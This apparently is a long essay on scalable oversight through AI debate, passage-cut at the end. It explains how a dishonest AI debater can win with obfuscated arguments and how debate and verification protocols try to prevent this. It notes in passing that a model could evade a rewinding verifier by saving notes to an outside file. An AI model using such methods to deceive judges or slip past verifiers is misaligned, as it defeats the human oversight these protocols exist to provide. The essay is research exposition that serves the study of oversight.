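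Signatures remove the need for an honest opponent or a robust computation, but the verifier has to trust the signer. Someone must also have answered every question in the computation. If a person has to judge 96 million leaves, signatures spare the verifier from repeating those judgements, but the person still has to make each of them once.

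## Debate rules designed to cope with obfuscation

Signatures help a judge only after somebody has answered all the small questions. Several groups have instead changed the rules of debate so that an honest debater can win even when nobody can find the flaw in the opponent's argument.

Researchers assess a set of debate rules by two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest debater can win with a true claim, and soundness means that a debater with a false claim loses. Both are needed, because a judge who rejected every argument would satisfy soundness but never accept a true claim.

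### Writing out the whole argument

An error is easier to hide in an argument that nobody has to write out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore require the full version:

1. One debater writes out its whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge.
2. The other debater goes through all of it and names one step as wrong.
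3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The debate is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. Both limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The model would justify every clause, its opponent would object to one justification, and a lawyer would then have to read only a few sentences.

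In the debate about RSA-2048, an honest debater can use a Fermat test to show that the number is not prime. The test takes about 2,000 squarings and at most as many multiplications, so the debater can write out every step for the opponent to redo. The dishonest debater's argument that there are no factors relies on a separate division for each of the roughly 10^308 candidates up to the square root. The dishonest debater can't write out all these divisions, and if it skips some, its opponent can point to the gap.

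This protection requires writing out the whole argument. In the earlier example, a doubly-efficient debate takes a million written steps, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary debate, although the judge still reads only one. An AI system that relies on rules of thumb learned from its training data may be unable to write out such an argument. The 2023 paper leaves obfuscation as an open problem for arguments that are too long to write out.

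The paper also describes a version in which the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as in the debate about primes. The opponent can always identify which half is wrong because it can run the whole computation itself, which it can't do in an obfuscated debate.

People may also disagree about whether a step is right. Suppose a researcher asks a model to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out any with clear flaws. For each study, the debater estimates what share of people would find a clear flaw, say three quarters. The study is then left out at random with that probability. Both debaters contribute a random number to the random draw, so neither can control the result. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it.

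The size of that sample grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes in the individual judgements. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point can shift the conclusion's probability by five points, K is at least 5. When every one of T judgements matters, K can be as large as T, and polling people about one disputed step would then take more answers than the argument has steps.

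Even with K at 1, the judge has to measure the share of people to within 1/600. That would take about 260,000 answers in an ordinary opinion poll, and about 20 million with the constants in the published protocol. Even then, the protocol guarantees only that an honest debater wins at least three debates in five and a dishonest one at most two in five, so the judge has to repeat the debate to be confident.

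Lean has checked a version of this theorem, but the paper reports no debates between models. Experiments in which a critic attacks a complete solution, such as Kenton and colleagues' training runs at Google DeepMind, have a similar structure. But their judge ruled on the final answer, not just the disputed step.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to pick out the false one, as in an ordinary debate. The prover then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. No one has to write out the whole argument.

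Code reviewers often work like the estimator. They may not be able to identify a specific bug but still have a good idea of where bugs are likely, so they ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the prover to a programmer who has to supply enough tests to show that the code is probably right, even if no single test is convincing.

The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability p that it is.
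2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of each depends on the others.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. An agreed rule combines the marks into a result v, which is 1 if the original claim holds and 0 if it doesn't.
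5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. At a leaf, the judge's ruling supplies v.

At each level the prover receives

c(v − p)

where c is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Above the leaves, this reward tests whether the estimator's probability for a claim fits the probabilities it later gives to the subclaims. Only the leaf compares the estimator with the judge.

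The rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each level down, so the judge's ruling counts most. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random using the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

### One false subclaim among a hundred

Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with q subclaims that must all hold. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, an opponent who had to name the false subclaim would have a 1/q chance of being right.

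The estimator can say that the claim is false, that exactly one of the q subclaims is false, and that each has a 1/q chance of being the false one. With 100 subclaims, each is then 99 per cent likely to be true. The random draw always marks exactly one subclaim false, so the claim fails, as the estimator predicted, and the prover earns nothing from this comparison.

Now the prover has to pick a subclaim and say which way the 99 per cent is wrong. If it says "too low", it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the subclaim is true, and loses 0.99 in the other case. On average it gains

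0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

If the prover says "too high", the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero. If the prover hides the error again at the next level, among 100 smaller subclaims, the estimator gives each of those a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false.

As under Barnes and Christiano's rule of conditioning, the estimator has to specify how the subclaims depend on each other. If it treated them as independent, the draw would often mark all of them true. That would contradict its output that the claim is false, and the prover could earn a reward for pointing this out.

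In this example, the estimator knew that the claim was false, but in general it needs only probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. If the prover could locate the error better than the estimator, it could earn a reward by saying where the estimator was wrong, which would help expose the flaw in its own argument.

### How an honest prover wins

A dishonest estimator might try to beat a true claim by giving it a low probability. For example, if 66 of 99 papers support the claim, ρ is rounded to 4, and the papers are leaves, the initial reward is worth up to 1/16 of a point, the comparison between the claim and its subclaims up to 1/4, and the judge's ruling up to 1.

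If the estimator tells the truth throughout, the honest prover gets only the initial reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. If the estimator gives the true claim a probability of 20 per cent, it cuts that reward to 0.0125 on average, but it then has to choose what to say about the papers.

If the estimator gives the papers truthful probabilities, the draw shows that the claim holds, and the prover collects a quarter of the 0.8 gap. Otherwise the estimator has to doubt the papers as well. With a sensitivity of 4, it can cut the claim's probability by 0.8 only if it is off by at least 0.2 on some paper. The prover picks that paper, and the judge finds that the estimator was wrong.

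| Source of the prover's reward | Estimator tells the truth | Estimator doubts only the claim | Estimator doubts the claim and the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Comparison with subclaims | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Judge's ruling | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

Either way, the estimator does worse by lying. The two totals are equal because the rewards grow enough to offset how an error spreads over the subclaims. In a tree with d levels of splitting, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power the estimator has.

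### Why some true arguments lose

This defence fails when the honest argument is conjunctive, meaning that all its subclaims must be true. Suppose there are 100 subclaims and all of them are true. The estimator can still claim, as before, that exactly one is false and give each a 99 per cent probability of being true. Those probabilities are consistent with its answer that the overall claim is false.

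The honest prover picks a subclaim and correctly says that 99 per cent is too low. The judge agrees, and the prover gains 0.01. With the rewards set for a sensitivity of 4, a truthful estimator would have had to give the prover 0.0625, so the estimator profits by lying. The dishonest prover in the previous example averaged zero. In both cases, the judge will almost certainly see a true leaf.

If the designers of a debate set ρ to 100, the estimator would lose by lying about this argument. But the initial reward would shrink to 1 in 10,000, so training would have to detect a very small advantage for telling the truth. With several levels, the advantage shrinks much further.

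Soundness doesn't require a stable argument. For any prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that a larger estimator can make smaller. A prover that lies about a tenth of the questions therefore gets at most 0.9/ρ^(d+1) plus η, which is less than it could earn by honesty if η is small enough. Developers could also use the average reward as a warning. If the task has no suitable stable arguments, the reward stays below the honest level.

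The bound is an average over many questions. A prover that is honest about 99 questions and lies about the hundredth can still earn nearly the full reward, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch that lie. This may be acceptable in training, but it offers less protection to someone who needs a correct answer to one important question.

### An estimator that nobody knows how to build

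Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists by showing how to construct one. They start by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. They then look for a way the prover could tell these estimates from the truth, correct the estimates accordingly, and repeat. The number of corrections is limited and doesn't depend on the size of the prover's neural network.

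Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find it by other means.

The limit on its size can also be very large. For questions of length n that each split into q subclaims, the proof gives an estimator whose size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

The estimator can consult the prover at every step. The exponential factor arises because the proof handles all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims separately. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion with 10 subclaims and about 10^89 with 99, so this proof gives no practical estimator for the example about papers. The factor is an upper limit, and a better construction might have a much smaller one.

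The theorem assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. They suggest reading the estimator's estimates from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers. They report no experiments of their own.

Guan and Hou tried this protocol on small Llama models. In a sample debate, their estimator gave almost every subclaim a probability near 50 per cent of being true, which is a poor response to obfuscation. If one subclaim in 100 is false, a prover that picks a subclaim at random and challenges the 50 per cent estimate as too low will gain 0.49 on average.

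### The mistake in the first version

The 2025 version of the main theorem relied on a definition of stability that didn't cover everything an estimator can do. The definition was based on the probability of each subclaim given the results for earlier subclaims. An argument counted as stable if small errors in all these probabilities led to an even smaller error in the conclusion. The theorem used arguments in which the error at least halved at each level.

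This works when the errors are independent. If all 99 papers support a claim and the estimator gives each a separate 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there is almost no chance that at least 50 are wrong, so the estimator's doubts about individual papers barely affect the majority's conclusion.

But the estimator may assign a 90 per cent chance that all the papers are sound and a 10 per cent chance that none is. Each paper is then still 90 per cent likely to be sound, but so is the conclusion, and the error hasn't shrunk. The old definition doesn't cover this case because, once the draw has marked one paper as wrong, the estimator gives every later paper no chance of being sound, which isn't a small error.

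An estimator can lower the conclusion's probability even further, to about 80 per cent, by assigning a probability of about 20 per cent to a random set of 50 papers being wrong, even though each paper still has a 90 per cent probability of being right.

The correction by Chen, Li and Xun compares each subclaim's overall probability with the truth and allows for errors that occur together. The error in the conclusion can then be up to ρ times the largest error in a subclaim, and ρ is at least 1 when the subclaims can affect the conclusion. In the first version, an honest prover was supposed to earn a reward of almost 1/n on a question of length n. The corrected reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which depends on how sensitive the argument is and how many levels it has.

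The correction also affects a remedy proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which is to make an argument more stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking the majority. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 facts, each supported by five sources. If sources err independently, a majority of the five is much more reliable than a single source. But someone who can choose which sources are wrong can overturn the conclusion with only three errors about one fact. The sensitivity measured over all 500 sources is about 167, compared with 100 for the facts alone.

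The remedy also depends on knowing that the sources are independent. Five news reports, for example, may all repeat one press release. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the debate doesn't check for independence, so somebody has to establish it separately. If the sources share an error, the prover can win by honestly reporting a majority that is wrong.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes objected in 2025 that the result should not much change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive decomposition, which means repeatedly splitting a task into smaller ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank her for probing the stability requirement, which they describe as a primary limitation of their work and say they are still trying to understand.

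People hoped that recursive decomposition would let them check very long arguments, including those that need every step to hold. Prover-estimator debate stops a dishonest debater from gaining an advantage with an obfuscated argument of that kind, but an honest debater whose argument also depends on every step loses too. The honest debater still has no way to show the judge that its argument isn't obfuscated.

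The new protocol has the advantage of changing which mistake the judge makes. Under the old rules, a dishonest debater can win with a false claim because its opponent can't find the error, and training then rewards deception. The judge may instead reject a true claim under the new rules, which makes the system less useful but doesn't teach it to deceive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this distinction when they say their result needs stability for usefulness but not for safety.

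The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many of the arguments people care about are stable or could be restated in a stable form. Arguments that draw on many studies may often qualify, but a plan with dozens of necessary steps doesn't. The theorem can't establish which kind is more common.

### Making the debater show that its argument is stable

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same class of arguments. The opponent no longer estimates whether anything is true. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit for ρ, a number of levels, and a rule for combining subclaims. The debate then runs as follows:

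1. One debater answers the question, splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the agreed rule doesn't lead from these statements to its answer, it loses at once.
2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity of the split. If this is above the limit, the debater loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from that calculation, and the debate moves to it.
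4. At a leaf, the debater wins if the judge agrees with what it said about the leaf, and loses if not.

With a limit of 4, a claim supported by 66 of 99 papers passes the test, but one supported by exactly 50 fails, even if all 50 papers are sound. Even if the claim is true, the debater has to find a less delicate argument or lose.

A conjunctive split can still pass if it is narrow enough. Four subclaims that must all hold have a sensitivity of exactly 4, and a debater can split each into four more. After four levels, the argument has 256 leaves, the most a fully conjunctive argument can have under these limits. The argument about papers can have 96 million leaves in four levels because many of them can be false without changing the conclusion.

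If such a tree exists and an honest debater can find it and answer every subclaim, the debater always wins, whatever its opponent does. A debater with a false answer loses any one debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. It can't lower this minimum by choosing obscure subclaims, because the opponent doesn't need to understand them. The judge can repeat the debate to raise the chance of catching a false answer, which takes the extra work calculated earlier.

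This guarantee applies to each question separately. A debater that has answered thousands of questions honestly still faces at least the guaranteed chance of being caught if it lies about the next one. Under prover-estimator debate, a rare lie may affect the average too little to be noticed.

In the new protocol, honesty is also a dominant strategy, which is a debater's best choice whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best probabilities depend on the prover it faces, so an estimator trained against one prover may do badly against another. The opponent in the new protocol uses the same strategy against everyone. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their paper contains no experiments.

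The calculation is easy for a majority vote, which gives all the supporting papers equal weight. For an arbitrary rule, the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, so the debaters need a rule that is simple to analyse, and they have to agree that it is right. Under the protocol, a debater can lose for proposing a split whose validity is too hard to verify, which also excludes some correct arguments.

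These rules make little use of the opponent's intelligence. The opponent may know far more than the judge about the subject, but it only has to calculate weights and pick at random. Li and colleagues ask whether other rules could handle more sensitive arguments by using the opponent's knowledge or the other debater's limited computing power. Their lower bound rules this out if checkers can only query human judgement as a black box.

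### Doing without a second debater

If the opponent's part is mechanical, the judge might not need a second AI system. Chen and colleagues want to avoid one because debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one is truthful. They worry most about the second assumption, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting.

A set of protocols from July 2026 uses one AI system and a verifier with much less computing power. The protocols apply only to robust computations, in which the AI system can claim a wrong result only if more than a small fraction ε of the human answers it relied on are wrong. If ε is 1 per cent and the claimed result is wrong, checking 300 of those answers at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong one.

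But the AI system could change its answers once it knows which ones the verifier wants to see. It might answer all 300 questions correctly while basing its conclusion on a different set of answers. The verifier can't prevent this by reading the whole list in advance, because the list may be far too long.

Chen and colleagues require the AI system to commit to its full list of questions and answers before any checks begin, by sending a checksum, a short value calculated from that list. During the check, the system must prove that the answers it reveals belong to a list with that checksum and that this list leads to the claimed result.

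Questions that depend on earlier answers need more care. For example, an AI system reviewing a contract may ask about a clause's effect only after someone has said the clause is valid. The protocol sorts such questions into levels and works back from the last level to the first, checking at each level that the questions follow from the answers from earlier levels. Without this check, the AI system could give correct answers to the wrong questions.

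One version of the protocol is secure even against an AI system with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with the size and depth of the computation. Another version uses cryptography to reduce this work, but assumes that a cheating system has limited computing power.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to avoid both drawbacks. After the model has worked out its list, the verifier saves the model's state, asks for one answer, then restores the saved state before asking for another. The model doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to the whole set of checks. Cross-examination in debate relies on saved copies for a similar reason.

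Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and says which laws the company has broken. The verifier would ask human experts about a small number of points instead of having them read everything. An honest model always convinces the verifier, while a cheating model, however powerful, succeeds at most a third of the time in one run, and repeated runs make its success much less likely.

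The method fails if the model can keep information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, a model that can write to an outside file could save notes about earlier questions. With an AI agent that has internet access, the verifier would have to control many such places.

The verifier also has to process a full description of the computation once, before the checks begin. That work is worthwhile if the verifier will use the same computation on many inputs, but a single long argument that an AI system has just composed may never be used again. The argument must also be explicit enough to express as a fixed network of simple operations and questions, whereas a debater can split a claim as it goes along.

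Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations that used a small image classifier in place of human judgement. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and each computation called it between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier typically needed about 76 calls, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. Verification was faster than running the computation directly only when the computation made more than about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

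Such a small number of checks can give that much certainty only if a wrong result requires many wrong answers. If the checks are uniformly random, about 30 per cent of the answers would have to be wrong. The trial shows that the protocol can be fast on very robust computations. However, the trial didn't use a language model, and the guarantee wouldn't cover an argument with a single hidden flaw.

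## When it is reasonable to reject an argument without finding its flaw

A judge may still have to decide about an argument that needs every step to hold and in which nobody has found a mistake. An honest debater who can't find the flaw can only reason as follows:

1. If every step of the argument is right, the conclusion is true.
2. The conclusion is false.
3. Therefore at least one step is wrong.

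This reasoning is valid even if the critic doesn't know which step is wrong. Whether it succeeds depends on premise 2. To accept that premise, the critic needs a reason that is independent of the disputed argument and stronger than the combined case for all its steps.

### Moore and the pencil

Philosophers know this reasoning as a reply to scepticism. G. E. Moore (1962), in *Proof of an External World*, claimed to prove that things exist outside our minds by holding up one hand and then the other. He admitted that he couldn't prove the hands were there, because he would first have to prove he wasn't dreaming. But he thought he could know things he couldn't prove.

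In another essay, Moore answers Bertrand Russell, who had argued that nobody can know for certain that the object in front of them is a pencil. Moore finds four assumptions in Russell's view:

- We don't know such things immediately.
- They don't follow logically from anything we do know immediately.
- Our belief in them must therefore rest on analogy or induction.
- Nothing that rests on analogy or induction is certain.

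Moore replies that he is more certain that he knows this is a pencil than of any one of these assumptions, let alone all four. He then asks how to decide which of the two it is rational to be more certain of, and leaves the question open.

Suppose Moore is 99 per cent sure that he knows it is a pencil. The probabilities he gives to each of the four assumptions being false must then add up to at least 99 per cent, so at least one of those probabilities must be almost 25 per cent. Moore in fact accepted the first three assumptions and disputed the fourth.

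Moore's comparison with each assumption fails in the logic example with 1,024 leaves. If a critic is 99 per cent sure that the conclusion is false and spreads the doubt evenly across the leaves, each leaf has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. The critic is then more confident that any given leaf is true than that the conclusion is false. The critic can still be right to reject the argument, because confidence that the conclusion is false should be compared with confidence that all the leaves are true together.

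### One critic who is right and one who is mistaken

A well-known false proof shows that 2 = 1. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero.

- Multiply both sides of a = b by a: a² = ab
- Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b²
- Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
- Cancel (a − b): a + b = b
- Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1

A pupil who is shown a proof that 2 = 1 and can't find the mistake is right to say that there must be one, because 2 is not 1. The proof assumes that a = b and later cancels a − b, which means dividing by zero.

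Now consider a proof that 0.999…, with nines going on for ever, equals 1.

- Let x = 0.999…
- Multiply by 10: 10x = 9.999…
- Subtract x: 9x = 9
- Therefore x = 1

Another pupil says that 0.999… is obviously less than 1, so one of these steps must be wrong. This time the pupil is mistaken, and every step is correct.

The two pupils reason in the same way, so a judge who hears only the reasoning can't tell which of them is right. They differ in their support for premise 2. Anyone can confirm that 2 is not 1 by counting. The belief that 0.999… is less than 1 comes from how the number looks on the page, and the pupil can't say how much less it is, since enough nines will make the difference smaller than any amount the pupil names.

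The judge should therefore ask the critic what supports premise 2. In the debate about RSA-2048, both debaters can say that the other's argument must contain a mistake, but only the honest one can point to a primality test that the judge could have someone run.

When the critic can offer nothing like that, the debate may stall. Lecture notes on Moore from the University of Notre Dame list two related objections to his proof: it begs the question, since it would convince nobody who disagreed with its conclusion, and it ends in a standoff. Even if Moore has good reason to keep his belief, his certainty is very little evidence for a judge who doesn't share it.

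Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when a person may refuse to be swayed by an argument that seems flawless, and when refusing is dogmatism. Kelly starts from David Lewis's idea of a Moorean fact, something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes both the idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims and Kelly's view that a judgement about a particular case should survive a conflict with a general principle.

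The philosopher William Lycan quotes a political version of this worry, that such reasoning favours defenders of the status quo. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post thought that most real disputes have this difficulty. The reader argued that wrong beliefs come in sets that support one another, so people with opposed worldviews can't settle anything by comparing proofs. Another reader replied that the first reader's opponents might well say the same about him.

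### Why a long argument deserves less confidence than its steps

A judge with no opinion about the conclusion can still have a reason to doubt a long argument. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes this one contains at least one false statement. Both attitudes seem rational, but his beliefs can't all be true.

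Makinson's example is Raymond Wilder's 1952 mathematics textbook, whose preface acknowledges its errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

Suppose a book makes 500 claims and the author is 99 per cent sure of each. The author should expect about five mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that there are none is less than 1 per cent.

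Henry Kyburg, who had found a similar puzzle about lotteries in 1961, proposed giving up the rule that a person who rationally believes two things must also rationally believe them together. The author can then keep all 500 beliefs without believing that the whole book is correct.

Critics ask why, if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable here, anyone should give up a belief on finding a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kyburg could reply that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread over many claims but troubling when it affects only a few. This tolerance helps an obfuscated argument go unchallenged, because the doubt is spread so thinly that no single step seems to need attention.

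Makinson himself tentatively replied that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole is not, so the author would have to change something to make it rational. Makinson later accepted, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and looked for criteria for when a person may keep them.

A history book with five mistakes can still be right about its main point. But if the 500 claims are steps in a conjunctive argument, a single mistake makes the argument fail, so the author shouldn't be confident of the conclusion because of that argument. This is a reason to withhold belief, but thinking the conclusion false would require separate evidence, like the primality test. For example, Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but the theorem is true.

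### Doubt about one's own deductions

In the preface paradox, risk builds up because the author combines many claims. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013), argues that long deductions from a single premise are risky too, even though by the rules of probability anything that follows from a premise is at least as likely to be true as the premise.

Schechter imagines a person who begins with one well-supported statement, deduces a second from it, then a third from the second, and continues for a very long time. Every step is simple, and the person makes no mistakes. But this person knows that people make slips, so he should think he has probably made one somewhere. Schechter concludes that it would be irresponsible for him to believe the last statement.

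If each step has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a slip, a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none, and a chain of 5,000 steps has about an 8 per cent chance.

Schechter traces the worry to John Locke and David Hume. Locke compared knowledge gained from a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to the next, getting dimmer with each reflection. Hume observed that no mathematician is entirely confident of a result right after discovering it.

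One possible reply, drawing on the work of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that if the person has reasoned correctly, he is justified in believing the conclusion. On this view, his self-doubt means only that he isn't justified in believing that he is justified. Schechter answers with an example from Adam Elga, in which a pilot calculates which way to turn and then discovers that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair his reasoning. The calculation is correct, but the pilot would be irresponsible to rely on it without checking.

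Another reply is that nobody can coherently distrust their own basic rules of reasoning. Lewis compared doing so to a consumer magazine rating a competitor above itself. Schechter isn't sure what is wrong with this argument, but he points out that it doesn't remove the main risk, which is that a person who trusts the rules of logic completely can still misapply one of them.

The doubt could also go on forever, since checking for slips is itself reasoning that may contain slips. Schechter answers that people should check as much as is reasonable given their limited time and ability, so those with greater abilities have a greater duty to check. By this standard, we should expect more checking from an AI system that can easily redo its work than from a person working by hand.

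Mathematicians can still rely on long proofs despite Schechter's argument, because other people usually check the proofs and compare the results with examples and with expert intuition. Schechter adds that when mathematicians believe they have a proof, there typically is a proof of that result or of a related one. A long argument that an AI system has just composed has not been through these checks and has no similar track record behind it.

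Philosophers haven't agreed on how much self-doubt should count against the original evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who saw someone up close and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. It isn't obvious what rule the witness should use to decide how far to trust what they saw. Schoenfield (2022) argues that reasoning aimed at the truth can't settle whether to defer to such doubts.

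### What a clean inspection shows

Checking some of an argument's steps should reduce doubt about it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of its 1,024 leaves is false, and otherwise all are true. If the judge checks 100 different leaves at random and finds that all of them are true, the chance that the argument contains a false leaf falls from 50% to about 47%.

If the argument is sound, this result is certain. If it contains a false leaf, the checks miss it with probability 924/1,024, or about 0.902. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the argument is flawed is now

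(0.5 × 0.902)/(0.5 × 0.902 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.474

so 100 clean checks have lowered it only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

| Different leaves checked, all of them true | Chance that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 512 | 33% |
| 922 | 9% |
| 971 | 5% |
| 1,024 | 0% |

By the same calculation, a critic whose strong independent evidence made them 99 per cent sure that the argument was flawed should still be 98.9 per cent sure after 100 clean checks. A critic who began with the same confidence for a bad reason will also end at 98.9 per cent, so the inspection does almost nothing to correct the mistake.

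### When a failed search counts for more

A competent critic doesn't pick leaves at random, so the critic's failure to find a flaw may tell the judge much more than a random inspection. How much more depends on the chance s that the critic would have found a flaw if there was one. Starting from an even chance of a flaw, the chance after a failed search is

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

Suppose an argument has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw. Searching for a flaw and not finding one lowers that chance to about 5 per cent if the search had a 95 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, but only to about 49 per cent if it had a 5 per cent chance.

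An argument is scrutable when s is high, meaning that a competent critic would find a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano expect an argument to be scrutable to an AI model when its structure matches the model's own concepts closely enough. But a debater who knows that s is high may still be unable to convince the judge of this.

Suppose the judge thinks that 5 per cent and 95 per cent are equally likely values of s, whether or not the argument is flawed. One failed search then lowers the chance of a flaw to 33 per cent. Ten failed searches, each with an independent chance of success, lower it only to about 23 per cent, because a flaw still unfound by then is almost certainly one that this critic has little chance of finding.

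The judge should be more cautious still if a dishonest debater can choose the form of the argument, because such a debater will choose one in which flaws are hard to find. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed, and the critic has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw in each of them. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed is still about 49 per cent. This is true even if the critic would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw in any of the sound arguments, had it contained one.

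The judge could estimate s by testing the critic on planted errors, but a critic who does well on this test may still miss the flaw in an argument built to defeat the critic's methods.

### Debating whether an argument is suspect

The reader's proposed further debate about whether an argument was obfuscated would in effect be a debate about s. If the honest debater could show that its opponent's argument was of the suspect kind, the judge could ignore the failure to find a flaw in it.

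Barnes replied that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be impossible to convey. She thought debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from reasoning step by step, and suggested that another method, imitative generalisation, might handle such knowledge. This method searches for a human-readable description of what a model has learned from data, which people can then use to make the predictions themselves.

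The further debate could run into the original problem, because the honest debater may need another long argument to show that the first is suspect, and the dishonest debater can claim that this new argument contains a mistake too. The dishonest debater can also accuse a sound argument of being obfuscated.

A judge might be able to use an expert's suspicion without understanding it, if the expert has a track record. Suppose that in past cases where the truth came out, an expert was suspicious of 80 per cent of the flawed arguments and 20 per cent of the sound ones. If a new argument had a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, the expert's suspicion would raise that chance to 80 per cent. To build such a record, somebody has to find out which past arguments were flawed. The record is also a poor guide to the suspicions of a debater whose reward depends on winning, because that debater gains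 by calling every opposing argument suspect.

### Ignoring arguments one cannot refute

A person without a reliable expert to consult may decide not to be persuaded by certain arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this policy in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox book on ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then had the same reaction to the rebuttals, and again to the replies to those rebuttals.

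He escaped from this by reading other unorthodox writers. Their theories were just as convincing, but they contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these arguments had to be wrong, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and chose to accept what archaeology professors say.

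Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for rejecting an argument without finding its flaw. If false arguments in a field are as convincing to him as true ones, then being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep his earlier view. If true arguments are only slightly more convincing, he should still change his view very little. Suppose a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and an argument for it is nine-tenths as likely to convince him if the claim is false as if the claim is true. Being convinced should raise the chance only to about 5.5 per cent.

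Alexander's reply differs from Moore's because he doesn't claim to know that Velikovsky's conclusion is false. His evidence is how easily writers in this field can persuade him. He limits the policy to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. His argument also seems to apply to a judge facing an AI system that can argue equally well for true and false answers.

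The policy also rejects sound arguments that are new. Suppose a person hears 100 equally convincing arguments for surprising conclusions, and five of them are sound. Rejecting them all avoids 95 mistakes but misses five discoveries. That is still better than believing them all, unless missing a sound argument is more than 19 times as bad as believing an unsound one.

A person who follows the policy will also keep their existing false beliefs. As Alexander points out, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange to people who grew up among believers. He thinks people who take unfamiliar arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

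Medicine partly avoids this problem. Alexander notes that responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for repeated trials and for institutions to sift the results. A sound new treatment can then gain acceptance without each doctor judging the argument for it. Debate rules that reject highly sensitive arguments provide no similar way for a sound conclusion to gain acceptance later, unless the debater can find a less sensitive argument for it.

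## What checking the premises of a strategic recommendation can establish

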